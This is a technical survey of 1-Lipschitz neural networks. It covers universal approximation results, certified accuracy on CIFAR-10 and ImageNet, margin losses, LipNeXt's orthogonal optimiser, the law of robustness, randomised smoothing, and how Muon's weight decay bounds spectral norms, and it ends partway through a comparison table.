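Even with exactly orthogonal weights, a type of network might be unable to approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions. The main tool for ruling this out is the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem of Anil and colleagues. Take a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output, on a closed and bounded region. Suppose that:

- the maximum and the minimum of any two members also belong to the family; and
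- for any two points, and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member takes those values there.

The family can then approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on the region as closely as we like. To prove this, let f be the target and ε the permitted error. For every pair of points x and y, we choose a member that agrees with f at both. With x fixed, each member stays below f + ε near its own y, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The minimum of the corresponding members is therefore below f + ε everywhere and still agrees with f at x. We construct such a minimum for every x, and the maximum of a suitable finite set of them is within ε of f everywhere.

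GroupSort networks suit this theorem because sorting computes maxima and minima. Anil and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, including when distances between inputs are Euclidean. Their proof constrains the rows of the weight matrices instead of the spectral norms. For Euclidean inputs, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and in later matrices the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses the same kind of constraint and shows that these networks can represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces.

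The proof fails for spectral norms because it places two networks side by side on the same input, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix of spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, but had not found a function that networks with spectral-norm constraints failed to approximate in practice.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) showed that MaxMin does restrict what these networks can represent, even when the input is a single number. For example, they cannot exactly compute a certain N-shaped function on the whole number line. The function has slope 1, then −1 over a stretch of length 2, then 1 again. Its values at −R and R differ by 2R − 4, so every layer must keep these two inputs at least 2R − 4 apart. The first matrix maps the number line to a straight line, and the first sort that has any effect bends this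 line so that its two ends no longer point in opposite directions. The distance between the images of −R and R then falls short of 2R by an amount proportional to R, which eventually exceeds 4. The paper proposes an N-shaped activation whose corners are learned in training.

Residual layers make ReLU usable again. With W equal to the row (−1, 1)/√2, no bias and τ = 2, the layer x − τWᵀReLU(Wx) leaves (x₁, x₂) unchanged when x₁ is larger and swaps them when x₂ is larger, so it computes MaxMin exactly. The theorem about lost slope does not apply because the shortcut bypasses the ReLU.

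Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded region. Their first theorem allows any width and depth. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layers. Existing CPL networks limit that norm to 1, a case that Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover.

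Their second theorem constrains every layer explicitly and fixes the width at d + 3 for inputs with d coordinates, or 3,075 for a 32×32 colour image. It relies on the fact that any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network uses d units to carry the input through all the layers. The other three units compute one linear piece at a time, compare it with the current minimum and keep a running maximum. Functions with more pieces require more depth but no more width. The construction places extra linear maps between the residual layers, so the theorem applies to a new architecture and not to standard CPL or SLL networks.

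All these theorems are for networks with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case of several outputs is unsolved. The proof by maxima and minima does not extend directly to several outputs, because vectors have no natural order. Murari and colleagues can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but their networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. Anil and colleagues have a result for several outputs, but only when distance between inputs and between outputs is measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

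Approximating each output separately is possible but weakens the bound. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes that if each of m outputs is 1-Lipschitz, the whole function has a Euclidean constant of at most √m. A classifier's certificate weakens less, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If each score is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length r changes the difference by at most 2r, so the certified radius is M/2 instead of M/√2, whatever the number of classes.

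Lébé and colleagues regard the expressive power of Lipschitz networks as an open question for regression, where all the outputs matter, and they left the part of their detector that predicts box positions unconstrained. The approximation theorems also do not show that training will find a good network of practical size. The N-activation paper observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

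## Accuracy and certified robustness of 1-Lipschitz networks, 2019 to 2026

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of M/√2 for each prediction, where M is the margin between its two highest scores. The layers don't make M large by themselves, so the network has to be trained for large margins. Brau and colleagues point out that without such training the certified radii can be correct but close to zero. Better losses, larger networks and extra data have raised certified accuracy considerably since 2019. But these networks still misclassify more images than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself causes this.

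### Losses that enlarge the margin

An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε if the network scores the correct class more than √2 ε above every other class. Most papers report ε = 36/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which requires a margin of about 0.2. A perturbation of length ε can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or every colour value in a 32×32 image by about two thirds of a step.

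Ordinary cross-entropy works badly at margins of this size. In a two-class network, the correct class gets a probability of 55% at a margin of 0.2 and 45% at a margin of −0.2, where the image is misclassified. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.45 and 0.55 respectively, so training pushes almost equally hard on both. An unconstrained network can leave this range by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. Its training therefore comes close to maximising the average margin, and a gain on an easy image can outweigh a mistake on a hard one.

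The hinge loss, max(0, √2 ε − M), stops pushing as soon as an example has the margin it needs. At ε = 36/255, a margin of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15 and a margin of 0.3 gives none. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training uses a smoother version, which subtracts an offset m, typically √2 ε, from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. In 2022 Prach and Lampert added a temperature t. For two classes the loss is then

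t ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches 0 this becomes the hinge loss with threshold m, and for large t it is nearly a straight line in M, which again rewards the average margin. With m = 0.2 and t = 1, the loss still pushes up a margin of 1 about half as strongly as a margin of −0.2. With t = 0.25 it does so about a twentieth as strongly. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures t help at large radii but reduce clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

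GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 ε (for L = 1). If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and ε is 36/255, the extra class has the highest score, 1.0, so the prediction is not certified. If the runner-up's score is 0.6 instead, the extra class scores 0.8, which is below 0.9, so the prediction is certified at that radius. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then trains the network for both accuracy and certification.

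Two later losses allocate the margin more selectively. EMMA sets the offset for each image according to its current runner-up, so that the network has to build a large margin against the class that is close. Logit annealing, introduced with the BRO layer, weakens the push for a larger margin on images whose margin is already well above the target. Brau and colleagues describe such losses as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. The budget is limited because M changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so it cannot exceed √2 times the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

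### Certified accuracy since 2021

The table shows CIFAR-10 results without extra training data, compiled in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). LiResNet is a residual network trained with an estimate of its product bound added to the loss, and BRONet is built from BRO layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
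|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021) | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT (2022) | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL (2022) | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
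| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

In five years, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 11.8 points and clean accuracy by 10.4. Progress at larger radii was less even. AOL still has the best certified accuracy at 108/255, which it reaches by giving up more than 13 points of clean accuracy compared with the larger LipNeXt. The larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as they enlarged the network further, and attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

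Generated images reduce the overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy. Seven earlier methods trained on generated data had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%, so the choice among them mattered much less than the data did.

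ImageNet is harder. For each radius Hu and colleagues trained a separate model, aiming at 1.5 times the radius they tested.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
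| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet trained with extra data, which has a twenty-third as many parameters.

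### How LipNeXt works

Instead of converting a free matrix on every forward pass, LipNeXt stores an orthogonal matrix X and updates it so that it stays orthogonal. An ordinary step X − ηG, where G is the gradient and η the learning rate, would break the constraint. For a very small change D, the matrix X + D is still orthogonal only if XᵀD + DᵀX = 0, which says that XᵀD is skew-symmetric. The optimiser therefore keeps only the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG,

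A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

and replaces X with X exp(−ηA). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. For example, let X be the 2×2 identity and let G have rows (1, −2) and (0, 3). Then A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and a step with η = 0.01 rotates the plane by 0.01 radians. The entries 1 and 3 on the diagonal of G, which would have shrunk the matrix, drop out.

The exponential is slow to compute exactly, but the steps are small because large networks need learning rates of around 0.001, so LipNeXt can truncate the power series. For a step A, it uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, adds the cubic term up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term up to 1, and computes the full exponential above that. SOC also truncates the series, but needs more terms because it applies it to the whole weight matrix, which has a much larger norm than one step.

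At each step, truncating at A² stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + t⁴/8 for a rotation by an angle t, which is at most 1.0000002 when the norm is below 0.05. Over 10,000 steps the error could grow to 0.2%, and that would compound across 32 layers. LipNeXt therefore computes a singular value decomposition of X at the end of every epoch and sets all the singular values back to 1.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that stabilises training by moving the weights halfway back to an earlier point every few steps. Because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, LipNeXt adds up the recent steps, goes back to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum of those steps as a single rotation. Removing either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by less than one point.

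LipNeXt has no trainable convolution kernels, so it must combine neighbouring pixels another way. According to a theorem stated by Hu and colleagues, a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image.

Their proof has a gap because it relies only on the kernel's squared entries summing to 1 and its entries summing to 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions and preserves all distances on a ring of three pixels. The theorem holds when the kernel is at most half as wide as the image. For a single row of pixels, if the kernel has more than one non-zero entry, a copy can be shifted until its first non-zero entry lies on the original's last one. Only these two entries overlap, and their product is not zero, so two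 rows of the convolution matrix are not perpendicular.

A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. This construction is closely related to BCOP. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels lowered it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about where things are in the image.

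LipNeXt uses only ordinary matrix products and shifts, so it trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet needs complex arithmetic that current software supports only at higher precision. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

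Certified accuracy keeps rising with network size, but slowly. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. That took 16 times as many parameters, so each doubling of the parameters added less than two points on average. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

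Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit the shape of its decision boundary. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until its predictions matched 99.96% of the labels.

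In their account, the loss is what made these networks seem weak. Their temperature τ multiplies the scores, so it corresponds to 1/t above. With very large τ, the best 1-Lipschitz function is as accurate as an unconstrained network. With very small τ, the loss for a score f and a label y of 1 or −1 is approximately

ln 2 − τyf/2,

and minimising it maximises the average of yf. The best function is then the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, which has the largest possible average certified radius (counting mistakes as negative) but can be a terrible classifier.

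For example, suppose the two classes sit at alternating points along a line, negative then positive, with a little of the positive class's mass shifted towards the right-hand end. More positive than negative mass then lies to the right of any point between the two ends, so the best critic rises steadily from left to right. A single cut-off on that critic's score classifies little more than half of the points correctly, even though the classes are cleanly separated and a 1-Lipschitz function that measures the distance to the nearest boundary would classify them all correctly.

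Béthune and colleagues tuned τ to train a small 1-Lipschitz network to 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches without extra data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, depending on the loss.

These results show that 1-Lipschitz layers alone reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly. But the rescaling argument does not show that a network can have both high accuracy and large margins, because dividing the scores by L also divides the margins by L. Training for larger margins lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the same two-billion-parameter architecture reached 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1.

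An accurate classifier with large margins probably exists for image datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic", and Béthune and colleagues cite it for the finding that the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are separated. Prach and Lampert also note that people recognise images accurately despite tiny perturbations. The two main explanations for why training does not find such a classifier are that the networks are too small and that there is too little data.

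### The law of robustness

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random points with random labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). Fitting n points in d dimensions takes about n/d neurons, but at that size the conjecture implies a constant of at least about √d. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, about 16 neurons would be enough to fit the data, but the constant would be at least about 55. A small constant would require about 50,000 neurons, one per point.

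A network with one neuron per data point can fit random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere with a Lipschitz constant of 10. The points are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the unit 10 ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the point xᵢ and 0 at all the others. The network adds up these units, each multiplied by the sign of its point's label.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general version. For a network of any depth with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithms. The idea of the proof is short:

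1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L. For many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, f(x) is almost always close to its average. The chance that it is off by 1 or more is about e^(−d/L²). This property is called isoperimetry.
2. If the labels are random signs, f has to be near 1 on about half of the points and near −1 on the rest. Its average can't be near both, so f fits all n points with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²).
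3. A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p functions that differ noticeably. Unless p is at least about nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, weights of bounded size and training error below the noise level. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows why the proof depends on isoperimetry, which improves on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of any bounded quantity, only when L is below about √d. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, which proves the original conjecture for them up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel out, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have a sharp kink, however large its weights. Bubeck and Sellke had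 already shown by counterexample that the limit on the weights is necessary for three-layer networks.

Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet, which they call highly speculative. Using 14 million images and a guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, they arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. The usual benchmark has only 1.28 million training images, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. LipNeXt, with 2 billion, is within that range. However, Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, and with that figure about 50 million parameters would be enough. The law therefore explains why robust networks should be large, but it can't be used to determine whether current ones are limited by their size.

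### How certified accuracy grows with data

Prach and Lampert tested the effect of network size on CIFAR-10 and found that it was not the limiting factor. They trained an eight-layer fully connected AOL network for 3,000 epochs with an offset of √2, to target a certified radius of 1. The network was large enough to certify nearly every training image at that radius, but it did much worse on test images.

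They then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points takes 16 times as many images. The gains also shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as their MNIST results show. More computation without more data helped much less. Convolutional and fully connected networks reached similar certified accuracy after long training, although convolutions help ordinary image classifiers a great deal.

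A theorem in the same paper shows that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and a last coordinate that is tiny. The sign of the tiny coordinate is the label, and it depends on the other coordinates through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier can get every label right by using the tiny coordinate. A small perturbation can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and it can only guess on patterns of the other coordinates that it has not seen. With d = 23 there are about 4.2 million patterns, so a robust classifier trained on 50,000 examples sees at most 1.2% of them and gets less than 51% of labels right on average.

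CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered from most to least variation across the dataset. When the first 512 of the 3,072 components were removed, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. An ordinary network that used only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, classified 43% correctly. Much of the information that helps a network generalise therefore lies in directions with so little variance that a small perturbation can erase it.

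LipNeXt's gains from size are consistent with this, because Prach and Lampert expected larger networks to help once there was much more data, and Hu and colleagues found that they did on CIFAR-10. Enlarging LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters with generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%, whereas enlarging it without them eventually lowered certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 evidence supports too little data more strongly than the other explanation, but the question is still open for ImageNet.

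### Randomised smoothing at larger radii

At radius 1 on ImageNet, 1-Lipschitz networks are far behind another method, randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter brought to ImageNet in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each colour value and the two leading classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified radius is

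(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, a radius of 1 requires 97.7% of the votes. Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, as Brau and colleagues explain, because Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the underlying network does.

Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of their ImageNet test images at radius 1. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing images to a large pretrained classifier, and certified about 54%, with a clean accuracy of 77%. LipNeXt's 22.4% in 2026 is well below both certified figures, though it used no extra data.

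LipNeXt certifies an image with certainty in a single run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs. A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%, because it rests on a sample of votes. Hu and colleagues say that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests of it have used 1,000 images or fewer.

### Object detection

Outside image classification, 1-Lipschitz layers have so far mostly made networks harder to attack, without providing certificates. Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, a Lipschitz-constrained version of SSD, a detector that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. The detector merges overlapping boxes at the end, which makes guarantees difficult. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 in which a detection is correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The table shows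 the results under an attack on the box positions.

| Images | Attack radius | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (road scenes) | 1 | 79.8 | 27.5 | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | 95.1 | 1.6 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 3 | 78.7 | 2.6 | 56.6 | 33.2 |

The Lipschitz constraint reduced clean performance only slightly on road scenes and runways, but by 22 points on the more varied Pascal VOC images. As in classification, changing the temperature of the loss improved either clean performance or robustness at the expense of the other. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as SSD, but runs at the same speed once trained.

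The constraint can also be combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and a less tightly constrained variant of LipSSD this way, using the same procedure, and attacked them at radius 5 on Pascal VOC. The LipSSD variant scored 53.7 and SSD scored 38.4 against a label-changing attack that neither network had seen in training. SSD did slightly better against the two attacks used in training.

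## When weight decay does bound the spectral norm: the Muon optimiser, 2024 to 2026

LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by controlling the direction of every optimiser step. Controlling only the size of the steps is simpler, and it lets ordinary weight decay limit the spectral norm. Under gradient descent, a layer's largest singular value settles at p/λ, where λ is the decay strength and p, the push from the loss gradient, is unbounded. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, gives every step about the same spectral norm, so p can't go much above 1 and the layer's spectral norm can't stay much above 1/λ.

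### How Muon builds an update

Like most optimisers, Muon keeps a running average C of recent gradients. It then replaces C with the orthogonal matrix O nearest to it in Frobenius norm. The singular value decomposition writes C as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values. The nearest orthogonal matrix is UVᵀ, which keeps the directions of C but stretches all of them by exactly 1. With learning rate η, the update is

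W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

Suppose C has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so its singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. Then O has rows (0.894, −0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), a rotation by about 27 degrees. An ordinary gradient step would change W three times as much along one direction as along the other, while Muon changes both equally. The size of the gradient has no effect either, since multiplying C by 1,000 gives the same O.

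A full decomposition of every matrix at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates O with a method called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, give the usual version. It divides C by its Frobenius norm and then applies

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750XXᵀX + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

five times. Each round changes a singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, so small values grow quickly. A value of 0.001 reaches 0.47 in five rounds, while the Björck iteration would only bring it to about 0.008.

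This iteration can't converge to O with these coefficients, although Sato and colleagues write that it does. The coefficients add up to 0.70, so a singular value of 1 becomes 0.70 after one round and 1.11 after two. Singular values that have had time to grow end up between roughly 0.7 and 1.2. A practical Muon step can therefore have a spectral norm of about 1.2η instead of η, which loosens the limit on the weights by the same factor.

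Muon trains only the weight matrices, while AdamW usually trains vectors such as biases. A gain vector that multiplies activations therefore needs a separate limit. For a convolution, Muon works on the reshaped kernel, so the true norm of a 3×3 layer can be up to 3 times the norm that Muon controls.

### Where 1/λ comes from

Let w be the spectral norm of W. Decay multiplies it by 1 − λη, and subtracting ηO can add at most η. The norm can't grow any further once the two effects cancel:

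w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ.

The limit on the spectral norm, 1/λ, doesn't depend on the learning rate η. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 10. When the norm is 12, decay removes 0.024 per step and the update adds at most 0.02, so the norm must fall. When it is 8, decay removes only 0.016, so the norm may rise, but it can't pass 10. The learning rate does affect how fast a norm above the limit falls. In this example, the excess over 10 shrinks by at least 0.2% per step, so a norm that starts at 12 is at most 10.27 after 1,000 steps.

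Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, state the general result. Take any norm at all, and any sequence of updates O whose norm is at most b. If each step replaces W with W + η(O − λW), and ηλ is never above 1, then

‖W after t steps‖ − b/λ ≤ (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − ηₜλ) × (‖W at the start‖ − b/λ).

The proof applies the triangle inequality once per step. It assumes nothing about the loss, the data or the gradient noise, and the updates need not reduce the loss. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) had already proved nearly the same lemma for b = 1. *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) noted the 1/λ limit for updates of bounded spectral norm.

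Ordinary gradient descent lacks the bound b that the proposition requires. Clipping each gradient to a Frobenius norm of at most 1 would give b = 1, and weight decay would then limit the weight matrix's Frobenius norm to 1/λ. At λ = 0.0005, a common setting for gradient descent, this limit is 2,000.

Under Muon the Frobenius norm can also be large, though Sato and colleagues prove that it stays below about √r/λ, where r is the largest rank of any update. For a 1000×1000 matrix with full-rank updates and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 316, which the matrix reaches if all its singular values equal 10. The gap between the Frobenius and spectral norms made ordinary decay a poor guide to the Lipschitz constant, but it does not matter under Muon because the limit applies directly to the spectral norm.

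### Muon as a constrained optimiser

A little algebra turns the update into

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−O/λ).

The new matrix is a weighted average of the old one and −O/λ, whose spectral norm is exactly 1/λ. An average of two matrices with spectral norms of at most 1/λ also has a spectral norm of at most 1/λ, so once W satisfies this bound, it always will.

Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, recognised this as a form of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimising a function over a convex region. At each step, it finds the point in the region with the lowest value predicted from the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. When the region contains all matrices with spectral norm up to 1/λ, that point is −O/λ. The optimiser Lion, which changes every weight by the same amount up or down, is the same algorithm for a region that limits each entry to between −1/λ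 and 1/λ.

This reading changes the meaning of λ. In gradient descent, decay adds a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, even at the best solution. With Muon it sets a boundary. For a single weight w with loss gradient g, the quantity that the algorithm drives towards zero is

|g|/λ + wg.

It is zero when g is zero, or when w is at the boundary on the side the loss pushes it towards. So the decay does not shift a solution inside the region, and a loss that always falls as the weights grow, as cross-entropy often does, drives them to the limit.

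The guarantee of reaching such a point is weaker than the guarantee on the norm. Sfyraki and Wang prove that the average of this quantity over T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T, but a fixed batch size leaves an error that depends on the gradient noise. Variants that also clip the gradients avoid this error. Clipping changes only the input to the orthogonalisation, so the 1/λ limit still holds. Chen and colleagues prove convergence to such a point as the noise goes to zero, with a shrinking learning rate.

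Training experiments also tested the norm limit. With λ = 2, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 started with singular values above the limit of 0.5, and all of them were below it after about 400 steps. The limits also held for two image classifiers on ImageNet and two language models, with 100 and 300 million parameters, at λ = 2 and λ = 4. In a 500-million-parameter language model, AdamW had no comparable effect on the singular values.

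### What the limit allows

The product bound for twelve weight matrices shows how strong the decay has to be:

| λ | Largest spectral norm per matrix | Product bound for twelve matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10²⁴ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10¹² |
| 0.2 | 5 | 244 million |
| 0.68 | 1.47 | about 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

At λ = 0.1 the bound holds and is known before training starts, but it is too loose to be useful for a certificate. An overshoot of 1.2 in the Newton–Schulz iteration increases it by a further factor of nearly nine. Sato and colleagues used values of λ up to 0.2, which permit a spectral norm of 5 or more. A square matrix with He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, starts with a norm of about 2.8, so the limit may never take effect at those settings.

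Chen and colleagues tested λ values of 2 and 4, which would give a tiny product bound. But the networks they trained contain normalisation layers, so limits on the weight matrices don't bound the networks' Lipschitz constants.

The actual norms can also be far below the limit. A matrix reaches 1/λ only if every update pushes along the direction that it already stretches most. If the updates were instead independent random orthogonal matrices, the weights would behave like a random matrix with a spectral norm of about √(2η/λ). For η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 this is 0.63, against a limit of 10. Real training lies somewhere between these cases, and the norm it settles at depends on the learning rate, even though the limit does not.

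### What AdamW's decay limits

AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size, so the update to each weight is usually at most about 1 before multiplying by the learning rate. Applying the general proposition to the largest entry of a matrix then suggests that no weight can stay much above 1/λ. Xie and Li proved a version of this for AdamW using the full dataset at every step. If it converges, it converges to a solution of the training problem in which every entry is at most 1/λ, under a condition on its averaging rates β₁ (for the gradient) and β₂ (for its square).

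The proof is harder than Muon's because a single update can exceed 1. At the default rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a large gradient after many near-zero ones gives an update of 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Xie and Li therefore bound the average update. They trained a small two-layer transformer on newspaper text with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest entry stayed within the limit when the two rates were equal, or when ηλ was much smaller than 1 − β₂. With the default rates, ηλ was about 0.003, more than 1 − β₂, and the largest entry exceeded the limit. Typical language-model settings, such as η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, meet the condition easily. But Xie and Li also note that noisy gradients make the updates smaller, so the weights are unlikely to get near 1/λ.

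A limit on entries bounds the spectral norm only very loosely. It works like weight clipping with a threshold of 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is 10, which allows a 1000×1000 matrix a spectral norm of 10,000. Twelve such matrices have a product bound of 10⁴⁸, against 10¹² for Muon. A single AdamW step can also be much larger in spectral norm than a Muon step. If AdamW moves every entry of that matrix by 0.0003 in the same direction, the spectral norm of the change is 0.3, a thousand times the learning rate. A Muon step never changes the spectral norm by much more than the learning rate.

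### Seven ways to hold the norm down

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (also circulated as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*), compared seven constraints to find which makes the best use of Muon's bounded steps. All seven change the singular values of W but not its singular vectors. The table shows the result of applying each constraint once to a matrix with singular values 2.2, 2.1 and 0.5. The target norm is 2, and the two kinds of decay remove 10%.

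| Constraint | Effect on the singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks all by the same fraction | 1.98, 1.89, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay | shrinks only the largest by a fraction | 1.98, 2.1, 0.5 |
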